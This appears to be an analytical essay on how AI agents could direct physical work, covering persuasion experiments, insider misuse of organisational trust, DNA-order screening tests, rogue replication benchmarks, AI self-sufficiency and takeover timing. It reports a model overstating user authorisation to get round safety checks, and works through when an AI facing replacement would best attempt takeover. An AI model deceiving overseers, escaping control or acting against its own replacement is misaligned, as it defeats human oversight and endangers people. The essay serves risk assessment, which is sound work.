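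The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart. On the telephone, an agent can't talk five times as fast as a person, so it might lose much of this advantage.

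In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by professional canvassers.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had been asked to donate got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

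### From one conversation to months of direction

An agent that needs someone to do months of physical work has a harder task than the AI in these experiments. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys and risked at most a pound. A helper who rents a warehouse or collects equipment risks much more, and has time to notice broken promises and talk to friends. The agent also has to keep adjusting its instructions to events it may know about only from the helper's messages and photographs.

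An agent could contact 100,000 people and concentrate on the ten who respond best, so it wouldn't need to persuade the average person. Romance fraud works in roughly this way, and it shows that text messages from a stranger can influence some people for months. In January 2012, police in Buenos Aires arrested a physics professor whose suitcase contained about two kilograms of cocaine. He said he was carrying the suitcase for a model he had met online, and a court convicted him of smuggling.

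This is a better precedent for directing physical work than any of the experiments, but it also shows how such plans fail. Somebody had to give the professor the suitcase in person, and airport checks caught him. The criminals could carry on after losing a courier, but losing a helper would defeat an agent whose plan depended on that particular person.

### Organisations that already trust the system

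People who would ignore a stranger's message often act at once on an instruction from their employer. An agent that already handles a company's purchasing or staff rotas could get physical work done by issuing an ordinary-looking order. It would need access and a good sense of which requests seem normal, but much less persuasive skill than an outsider.

Fraud cases show how much people will do for a source they think they can trust. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used deepfakes to impersonate his colleagues. An AI agent working inside the company's own systems could make requests without impersonating anyone.

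This is close to the threat model behind the misalignment threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, accepts that this threat model applies to the model. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the incidents in cyber evaluations. Its internal monitoring also caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and it was dealing with software rather than a suspicious colleague, but an agent would need to make the same kind of false claims to misuse an organisation's trust.

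Co-workers, managers and auditors can all notice a suspicious request or refuse to go along with it. Requiring two people to approve large purchases makes this more likely, unless both approve whatever the system recommends. The organisation's normal business also limits what the system can do without attracting attention. A hospital's system could order a lot of medicine, but an order for 10,000 drones would be hard to explain.

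### Suppliers and machines

An agent can also order physical work from companies that sell it to the public. Workshops make metal parts from digital drawings, and contract laboratories run experiments to a customer's specification. The agent needs to describe exactly what it wants, pay for it and pass as a legitimate customer. Agents are well suited to writing specifications because this is digital work, but a mistake in one can take weeks to show up.

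Suppliers don't always know what they are making, and when they suspect something, it may be a long time before anyone acts. In the late 1980s, British companies made large steel tubes for Iraq. The buyers described them as pipes for the petrochemical industry, but they were parts of a giant gun. Customs officers seized the last of the tubes at a port in April 1990, about two years after one of the companies had raised doubts with the government.

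Many companies that make DNA to order screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design orders that would pass such screening and still work. The model met all the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model doesn't reliably succeed, and it doubts that a good score means a design would work in a real laboratory. Screening therefore still seems to be an obstacle, but the test is a poor guide to how large it is.

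An agent that controls machines through software doesn't need a human helper. It needs permission or a way to break in, and enough knowledge of the machine to make it do something useful. Two security researchers showed that remote control is possible in 2015, when they took over a Jeep through the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

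A hijacked machine can usually do only the job it was built for. A welding robot in a car factory can ruin cars or hurt someone nearby, but it can't leave the building to fetch parts. Operators will often notice that something is wrong and can cut the power. This makes existing machines much more useful for sabotage than for building anything new. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the limitation to shrink as companies make more robots. They may be right, but better control software can't substitute for robots that haven't been built.

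### Biology as the hard test

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the system supplies the knowledge and assistants in a biology laboratory do the physical work, which seem to be the two hardest things to combine. Whether this works depends partly on how much laboratory skill the assistants can learn from a text conversation.

Some of the knowledge that physical work requires is tacit, meaning that people can use and demonstrate it but can't fully write it down. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready, though a recipe can only describe it roughly. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them succeeded from published descriptions alone, and they needed contact with somebody who had already built one.

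*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI models can close this gap. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

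The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

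After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes values below one, so AI may not have helped. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI helped people more with getting started than with finishing.

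The trial would probably have missed a moderate benefit, because success rates were much lower than the roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it that Hong and colleagues had planned for. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is better evidence against a huge effect than a modest one.

Tacit knowledge may explain part of the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to move one's hands. But growing cells, which researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill, was easier than they thought, and more than half of the novices managed it with no teacher and no AI. The AI models did worse on ordinary knowledge, often giving participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Newer models may not make these errors.

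We can't infer from the trial what a trained scientist could do with the same help. An expert already has the manual skills and is more likely to spot a wrong answer, but also has less to learn. We can also infer little about people who are better at using AI or about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. In other respects, the trial was easier than real life, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one complete project.

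### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has a threshold for each kind of helper. CB-1 covers people with basic training who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 covers well-funded teams that want to develop new ones but lack a top specialist.

Anthropic now treats its leading models as having reached CB-1. It made this judgement for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and for Mythos 5.1 in September, and its *Transparency Hub* lists the same treatment for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The company says it is being cautious because it is hard to be sure that a model has passed the threshold. The trial of novices doesn't contradict this, because it used models from a year earlier and couldn't rule out a meaningful benefit.

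Anthropic judges that none of these models has reached CB-2, but it has become less sure. In June, its *Claude Fable 5* system card called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the company had also changed the threshold from models that could "significantly help" with novel weapons to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model that gives an expert team a lot of help might meet the old wording but not the new one. Thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

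Experts tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 and rated how much it helped. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None of the experts rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. One chemist gave it zero, although two others thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert.

Another exercise suggests that AI can make specialised training less important. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model.

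But all five biologists had doctorates, and the result was a written plan. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a harmful agent, reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The model tended to be too optimistic, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, while others carried them forward. A novice would be in the second group and would also lack the manual skill to recover when something went wrong in the laboratory. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence for Mythos 5.1, notes how much Anthropic's judgement depends on labour-intensive tests with people.

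The AI company can notice dangerous requests and refuse them. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company banned the scientists' accounts but couldn't say that they had intended harm. The same research can lead to a vaccine, so refusing to help can also hold back medical research. According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the company is confident that its 2025 models couldn't have given a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but it can't say the same of today's models. A company also can't monitor models that people download and run themselves.

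### Secrecy, scale and coordination

A skeptic can accept that all these channels exist and still think Yudkowsky and Soares have answered only the easier half of the objection. A computer can clearly get somebody to do something, but it is harder to get many people to do the right things in the right order, over a long period, without anyone raising the alarm.

Suppose that each helper has a 2% chance every week of quitting or telling someone. One helper lasts six months with a probability of about 59%:

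0.98^26 = 0.59

If the plan needs five such helpers, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them last is about 7%:

0.98^130 = 0.07

An agent could improve these odds by keeping spare helpers and by making sure that no one knows enough to be alarmed. Most of the tens of thousands of people who worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, for example, didn't know they were helping to make an atomic bomb. But Soviet spies still got into the project, even though the American government could openly restrict access with guards and fences and punish anyone who talked. An agent hiding from the authorities would have none of those advantages.

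Dividing the work also makes it harder to coordinate. Helpers who don't know what a part is for can't tell when it is the wrong size, so the agent has to catch all of these mistakes itself. The agent might be very good at this, because it could keep perfect records and talk to thousands of helpers at once. The evidence from 2026 is about single errands and short conversations, so we can't tell from it how well an agent would do.

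Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to use biological weapons failed even though it had money, expert staff and followers who would keep its secrets. Better technical advice might have changed that, so the thresholds for biological weapons matter even if agents never learn to run a large organisation. An agent would find it much easier to recruit a small group that already wants to do harm, because it wouldn't need to deceive the members.

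Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about superintelligence, which they would expect to handle secrecy and coordination far better than any human conspirator. That may be true, but it makes their answer depend on abilities well beyond software and research. They also point out that AI companies might put their systems in charge of fleets of robots without being tricked into it. The system would not need secrecy to gain control of the robots in that case, because its owners would be giving it the work for ordinary commercial reasons.

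## Could AI systems keep running without people?

Robots under an AI system's control would break down, as would the computers that the system runs on, and people now do nearly all the repairs. How much this need for human repairs protects us depends on how long the system has to keep running. To run for a few months, it may need only money and access to computers that its developer doesn't control, because people will keep the electricity on for their own reasons. To run indefinitely without people, it would need machines that could do all the maintenance and build their own replacements.

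### Survival on other people's computers

In 2024 METR described how an AI system could survive in the short term, in a threat model it called rogue replication. In this scenario, an AI model starts running on computers outside its developer's control, perhaps because someone stole it or it escaped. It makes money, buys more computing power, runs more copies of itself and evades attempts to shut it down.

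AISI uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test some of the skills AI systems would need to keep running without people. In one task, a model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping those copies running. AISI found no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being prompted.

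AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. The tasks are simplified and use simulated versions of outside services where possible. AISI treats failure on the tasks as good evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat success as proof that it can. The higher scores therefore remove one reason to think that models can't replicate.

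A model can be fairly good at each step and still fail overall. If replication takes four steps, and a model has a 60% chance of completing each one, it completes all four only 13% of the time:

0.6^4 = 0.13

At 90% per step, the figure is 66%. Repeated attempts could improve the odds in either case.

AI systems may be able to earn enough to keep themselves running, so money may not be the main obstacle. Suppose a large model needs eight powerful chips, which rent for $2.50 an hour each, or $480 a day in total. The median project in the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on freelance work, cost $200, so three such projects a day would cover the rent. The same chips can run many copies of the model at once. But the copies would also have to find clients and pass identity checks, which the index doesn't test.

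Shutdown is a bigger problem for an escaped AI system, because it still runs on somebody else's machines. Even copies that nobody finds would endanger themselves if they did too much damage to the economy they depend on.

### What has to keep running

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined the long-term kind of survival. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, with the physical infrastructure that supports them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The table lists the main things they would have to keep going, and its times are rough guesses.

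| What has to keep running | Work that people do now | When a stoppage would start to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Operate plants, deliver fuel, repair lines | Hours to weeks |
| Data centres | Replace failed servers, maintain the cooling | Days to months |
| Chip factories | Adjust and repair highly specialised machines | Years, as existing chips wear out |
| Mining and refining | Extract and purify quartz, copper and many other materials | Months to years, once stocks run out |
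| Transport | Move fuel, parts and materials between sites | Days to weeks |
| Repair | Find and fix faults in everything above, and in the robots | Immediately |

Chips are probably the hardest item to replace. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years and notes that each stage of production depends on a few companies in different parts of the world. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Most of the purest quartz comes from around one small town in North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped the mines in September 2024.

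AI systems wouldn't need a chip factory immediately. If everyone died, most of the demand for electricity would disappear, and the systems could use the world's existing chips and spare parts. They would need enough robots to keep a few power stations and data centres running while they built everything else they needed. That is much less than full self-sufficiency, but it is still far beyond what robots can do today.

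### Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when self-sufficient AI will exist. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

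Lee's main reason is that physical technology usually takes longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small robots delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and low profit margins slowed their spread.

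Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI would quickly make existing humanoid robots useful, and companies would have a strong reason to build more. She suggests that once production of good robots is clearly doubling every year, we should extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels.

Suppose that companies build 10,000 good robots this year and double production annually. After ten years they will have built about 10 million. In the tenth year alone they will build 5.1 million, but if each robot works for only a week and nobody can repair it, fewer than 100,000 will be working at any time:

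5,120,000 / 52 = 98,000

This is why Lee cares so much about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, but a robot with a worn-out elbow motor has to go back to the factory.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will be better at working things out from textbooks and experiments.

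Lee's thought experiment is a strong argument against the scenario in which an AI system kills everyone and then tries to learn chip-making. It is weaker against Cotra's forecast, in which AI systems and robots gradually take over the work while the experts are still there to teach them. Her second answer depends on how quickly a system can experiment. A wafer can take about three months to pass through an advanced factory, so a system that needs the finished chip before its next attempt gets about four attempts a year on each production line, though it could test many variations at once.

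Cotra expects money to drive the automation. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips, already cannot supply as many as AI companies want. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of less profitable products further up the supply chain. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would make those products, much as one language model learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions.

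Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation. A specialised robot bolted to the floor can do most of a job cheaply, and a person can carry parts to it and fix it when it breaks. This seems to be his best argument, because a company can make most of the possible savings by automating 99% of the work. Self-sufficiency requires the last 1% too, and no company profits from replacing its last few workers with more expensive machines. The argument would be weak if humanoid robots became so cheap that companies used them for every job.

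The last 1% could involve a lot of people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of human workers. She asked whether a few thousand could be enough once millions of robots did the rest. Lee thought not, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world, and if a mine in Chile needs somebody for one task, that person has to be in Chile.

Some evidence from the next few years would change Cotra's and Lee's minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies build and how much the robots improve, and Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. Cotra also wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it still needs. If specialised robots spread quickly but humanoids didn't, Cotra could see that as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would see it as a sign that people will remain essential.

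Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, instead of relying on robots and most of today's industry. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares this to flight, where we can build an airliner but not a machine that lands on a branch as efficiently as a bird. There is very little evidence for either view.

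### What is holding robots back?

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that robotics "isn't just an intelligence problem". One difficulty is a lack of data. Language models could learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable record of how hard a hand should grip an egg. Collecting such data takes time and real robots, and mistakes can break things. Simulations help, but they are more promising for planning and large movements than for delicate ones.

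Hardware is the other difficulty. An average man can lift about 20 kg in each hand, while Inference Magazine gives a limit of 9 kg for the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 kg for the Shadow hand, a leading five-fingered design. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, compared with 94 sensors in one hand from the Chinese company Unitree. AI could help design better materials and motors, but researchers would still have to build prototypes and test whether an artificial skin survives a month of hard use.

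One reader replied that people learn to steer a remote-controlled robot within hours, so a superhuman AI should be able to as well. There is some evidence for this. In late 2025 a person wearing a headset steered 1X's household robot NEO through loading a dishwasher and folding laundry, though slowly. People who have lost their hands can farm and weld with simple metal hooks, so a robot may not need hands like ours for most jobs. But a housework demonstration is weak evidence that a robot could loosen a rusted bolt inside a power station or work for months between repairs.

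More recent evidence gives Cotra some support. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a 2026 research note, cites Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for handling objects were trained with only about 1% as much computing power as leading AI models in other fields. The main limit appears to be a shortage of data, which could ease as companies deploy more robots. But customers can't generate much data with a robot until it is useful enough to sell.

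Production of humanoid robots is still small. Unitree shipped more than 5,000 in 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in more than ten American cities, are a better example of machines doing a hard physical job in public, but they can only drive, and people still maintain them.

### How fast could robots multiply?

If robots eventually could do all the work of making more robots, their number might grow very quickly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes this in three stages:

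1. **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work, and AI systems tell them what to do through phones or other devices. Forethought estimates that better workers, better management and more people in manual jobs could raise physical output about tenfold.
2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines replace human workers and build more factories and robots.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things much faster, and their number might double in days or weeks. Forethought's precedents are fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks.

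Forethought expects this growth to begin after AI research speeds up and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost immediately, but building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

The most important number is how long the first doublings would take. After subtracting the cost of materials, American manufacturers each year produce goods worth about half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Forethought thinks robots that work day and night under excellent management could reduce this to about one year, but its note ends with an estimate of "a few years". The calculation is very rough because it includes products like food and soap, which robots can't use to build factories, and leaves out mines and power stations.

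Suppose that 10,000 robots can already make more robots and everything the robots need. To reach 100 million, their number has to double just over 13 times. Forethought expects growth to speed up as production gets cheaper. The table assumes that the doubling time halves after every three doublings, which is within Forethought's range.

| Time for the first doubling | If the pace stays the same | If the pace speeds up |
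|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 years | under 6 years |
| 3 years | 40 years | 17 years |

Moving from one year to three changes the result by more than a decade, and both figures fit Forethought's estimates. The fastest case also becomes unrealistic near the end, when each doubling takes about three weeks, because large factories now take a year or two to build. And the count starts only when the robots no longer need people, a point Lee doubts they will reach soon.

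### Which outcomes need self-sufficient AI?

An AI system could cause mass death even if it didn't survive its own attack. It could start a war or help release a pathogen and then stop working when the power failed. Causing extinction is harder because the system would have to meet RAND's condition of running without human support, at least until the last people had died.

An AI system could also keep control by relying on human workers. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while they still depended on people for important physical tasks. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites her for a stronger claim, that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency.

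Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with this, though he thinks it will become possible a decade or more before robots can replace them. Refusing to work would also hurt people. They need electricity as much as an AI system does, so the staff of a power station would have a strong reason to keep it running whoever was in charge. The system would be more vulnerable in places that matter mainly to AI, such as data centres, where workers could walk out without leaving their own families in the cold.

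A takeover that removes human workers needs self-sufficient AI. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule people without robots, but would need infrastructure that worked without people to run a world without them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, similarly concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting such power speculative.

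Dependence on people is also a matter of degree. Cotra stresses that needing a million workers is very different from needing a thousand. An AI system would struggle to control a million people who didn't want to help it, but it might find a thousand who were willing or whom it could threaten.

### Would an AI system wait until it no longer needed people?

AI Impacts argues that an AI system would destroy itself if it killed everyone while it still depended on them. A system with long-term goals would therefore have reason to make sure first that it could maintain itself. It would have to test this by running power grids and making chips, which people would probably notice more easily than hidden intentions.

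Lee made a related argument in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He imagined an AI trying to build an army with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. It would need factory permits and thousands of skilled employees, some of whom would get suspicious. It could move to a remote island, but it would have to build ports and airports first, and governments would notice the deliveries.

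These are good reasons to doubt a sudden attack by a system that is thinking clearly and can afford to wait. But waiting has its own risks, because the developer might retrain the system or replace it. Suppose that a system would have a 10% chance of taking over today, and that the chance rises by ten percentage points for every year it waits. Its best plan depends on how likely the developer is to replace it each year:

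| Yearly chance of replacement | Best time to act | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | After 9 years, when success is certain | 63% |
| 30% | After 2 years | 15% |
| 60% | Immediately | 10% |

AI companies replace their leading models several times a year, so the lower rows may be more realistic. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that a system would be willing to wait if it expected its successors to have the same goals. It also leaves out the possibility that a system would prefer to bargain with people rather than risk everything on an attack that would probably fail.

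AI Impacts accepts that the argument doesn't apply to a system without long-term goals, and that some humans kill others and then themselves. A system could also overestimate its own abilities, or follow the orders of a person who doesn't care whether it survives. So we can't rely on AI systems to postpone mass violence until robots can replace us, although an early attempt would be more likely to fail.

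The other protection, that people would notice the tests, could weaken if Cotra is right about incentives. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she expects automated research to produce AI systems that quickly learn mining, electrical engineering and chip-making. Companies would then use those systems throughout the supply chain and measure how well they did. A system waiting for proof that it could manage without people could get it from those measurements, without doing anything suspicious.

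## Do agents' skills extend to work that cannot be checked quickly?

Agents have improved fastest at work where mistakes show up within seconds or minutes, mainly code and mathematics. Someone learning to run a mine or a power grid may not find out about a mistake for months. If agents' skills don't extend much beyond quickly checked work, an agent could be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at the long, uncertain projects that a lasting takeover would involve.

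Code and mathematics came first largely because companies improve their models by reinforcement learning. Each attempt needs a reward, and a computer can supply one cheaply by running tests on a program or checking a proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists games and factual questions among the tasks that a program can mark. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces this method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. In simplified form, the training tries to maximise:

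average reward − β × distance from the original model

The subtraction discourages the model from drifting far from the way it wrote before, and β sets how strongly.

### One training step

A task from METR's *Research Update* (2025) shows how this works, although METR used it to test a model and not to train one. The model has to write a function that cuts a piece out of a line of text, counting each emoji as one character even if the computer stores it as several. The human version came with 26 tests. One of them asks for the second symbol in a row of three, and passes only if the function returns a slice of pizza. A common form of the training would go like this:

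1. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
2. A program runs the tests. Suppose that two solutions pass them all and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.
3. The program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, so the passing solutions score +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25.
4. It adjusts the model to make the choices in the passing solutions more likely and those in the failing ones less likely.

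This whole process can take minutes, and a company can repeat it on many thousands of tasks. If all eight solutions fail, they all score zero after the subtraction and the model learns nothing, so it has to be able to solve the task at least occasionally.

Suppose the company gives the model the accounts of a regional bus operator and asks for a strategy to double passenger numbers in five years. The model can write eight strategies as easily as eight functions, but the operator can try only one, and the result will arrive long after the company has retired the model.

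The result would also be a poor guide to the strategy, because it depends on fuel prices, elections and luck. Suppose that a good strategy works 60% of the time and a mediocre one 40%. Even if the operator could somehow try both from the same starting point, the good one would work and the mediocre one fail only 36% of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

In another 16% of cases the mediocre strategy would come out ahead, and in the rest the two strategies would tie. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 100 trials of each. The fourth step also has a problem, because five years contain thousands of decisions and a single final number isn't enough to tell which ones mattered.

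Being able to repeat a task may matter as much as being able to check it. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel points out that agents have been slow to learn to use websites, even though it is easy to check whether they have booked an event or bought something online. He suspects that they can't practice enough, though he calls this an outsider's guess. A developer can copy a software project hundreds of times and let a model try the same change in each copy, but Amazon would block anyone who ran the same checkout a thousand times.

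### Can a judge replace the tests?

A company can avoid the five-year wait by having a judge score the strategies today, often a reward model trained on people's preferences to predict which answers they would like. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) describes such models as able to score almost anything but less reliable than a test. It instead turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark, though somebody still has to decide which answer is correct. That requirement is close to Wu's objection that people have to define a measure before AI can improve on it.

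*Where and What to Reward* (2026) compared rewards from a reward model with rewards from a checker. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker did. But gains on open-ended requests levelled off with a checker, whatever the model trained on. They kept growing only when the model trained on more open-ended requests with a reward model.

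This is evidence against the hope that training on enough mathematics will produce good judgment by itself. It gives less support to the expectation that agents will stay confined to checkable work, because companies can also train them using judges. The experiments used small models that gave single answers, so they provide little evidence about the largest agents working for days.

How much a model can improve by training against a judge depends on what the judge can recognise. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained one model to judge written proofs and another to check the judge's feedback, and according to Patel this worked. Sanderson thinks a model can tell a B essay from an A essay, but perhaps not an A essay from one that somebody would choose to read. Strategies are even harder to judge, since even experienced executives often disagree about a plan until they see what happens.

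### When people review the code

Even in software, tests don't check everything a project needs. In a 2025 study, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of its solutions and found that the projects could not have used any of them without changes. Even the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average, mostly because the agent had written too few tests of its own or left out documentation.

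In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI solutions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of human solutions that the projects had adopted, so METR scaled the results to allow for their strictness. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than under automatic marking. Roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

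It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores seemed to rise more slowly than automatic ones, but most of that difference disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available when they were released. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model had a single attempt, without the chance human programmers normally get to respond to criticism. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Tests can also be too harsh. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, found that some tests accept only the original programmer's way of solving a problem.

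Much of this gap is irrelevant to an attacker. Maintainers reject code that is untidy or hard to extend, but those flaws do not matter in an attack tool that only needs to work once. The gap matters more for an agent that has to maintain a large system for years, because small uncorrected faults accumulate.

Work also gets harder when the instructions are vague. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR acknowledges five differences between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring. The evidence on less clearly specified tasks is mixed. Experts rejected both papers that agents produced from unpublished research questions, while Claude's success rate on Anthropic's least clearly specified coding tasks rose to 76%. METR suggested in 2025 that models might be improving at the harder-to-score parts of software work about as fast as at the rest, but from a lower starting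 point. Today's weakness would then be a lag of perhaps a year or two, which is much less reassuring than a permanent limit.

### Forecasting

Predicting world events requires judgment about messy situations, but unlike a business strategy, a forecast eventually gets a clear score. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating, because they get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

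AI systems have become very good at forecasting. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd on the benchmark ForecastBench in about a year, as models overtook them. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters too. Other comparisons put AI systems slightly behind. Professional forecasters kept a small lead over 173 bots in a 297-question tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander estimated in July that the best AI systems would score about 31, compared with 36 for top professionals, and expected them to catch up in about six months.

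The claim of parity has two weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new models with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous critique (Dominus, 2026), examines the questions for which ForecastBench shows entrants the current prediction-market price. By August, no entrant had clearly beaten that price, so a system could do well on these questions by repeating it, as could the human superforecasters.

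Even so, near-parity with professionals is strong evidence that agents' skills can extend beyond work that tests and proofs can check. Developers can also shorten the wait for results by giving a model only the news available on some past date, asking what happened next, and scoring thousands of answers at once. This works only if the model hasn't already learned the outcomes.

This method doesn't work nearly as well for strategy. If a company raised its fares, the record doesn't show what would have happened if it had cut them. A strategist also has to change events, which forecasting doesn't require. Most of the tested questions resolve within months, so good scores on them don't establish skill at five-year plans.

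### Three time horizons for one model

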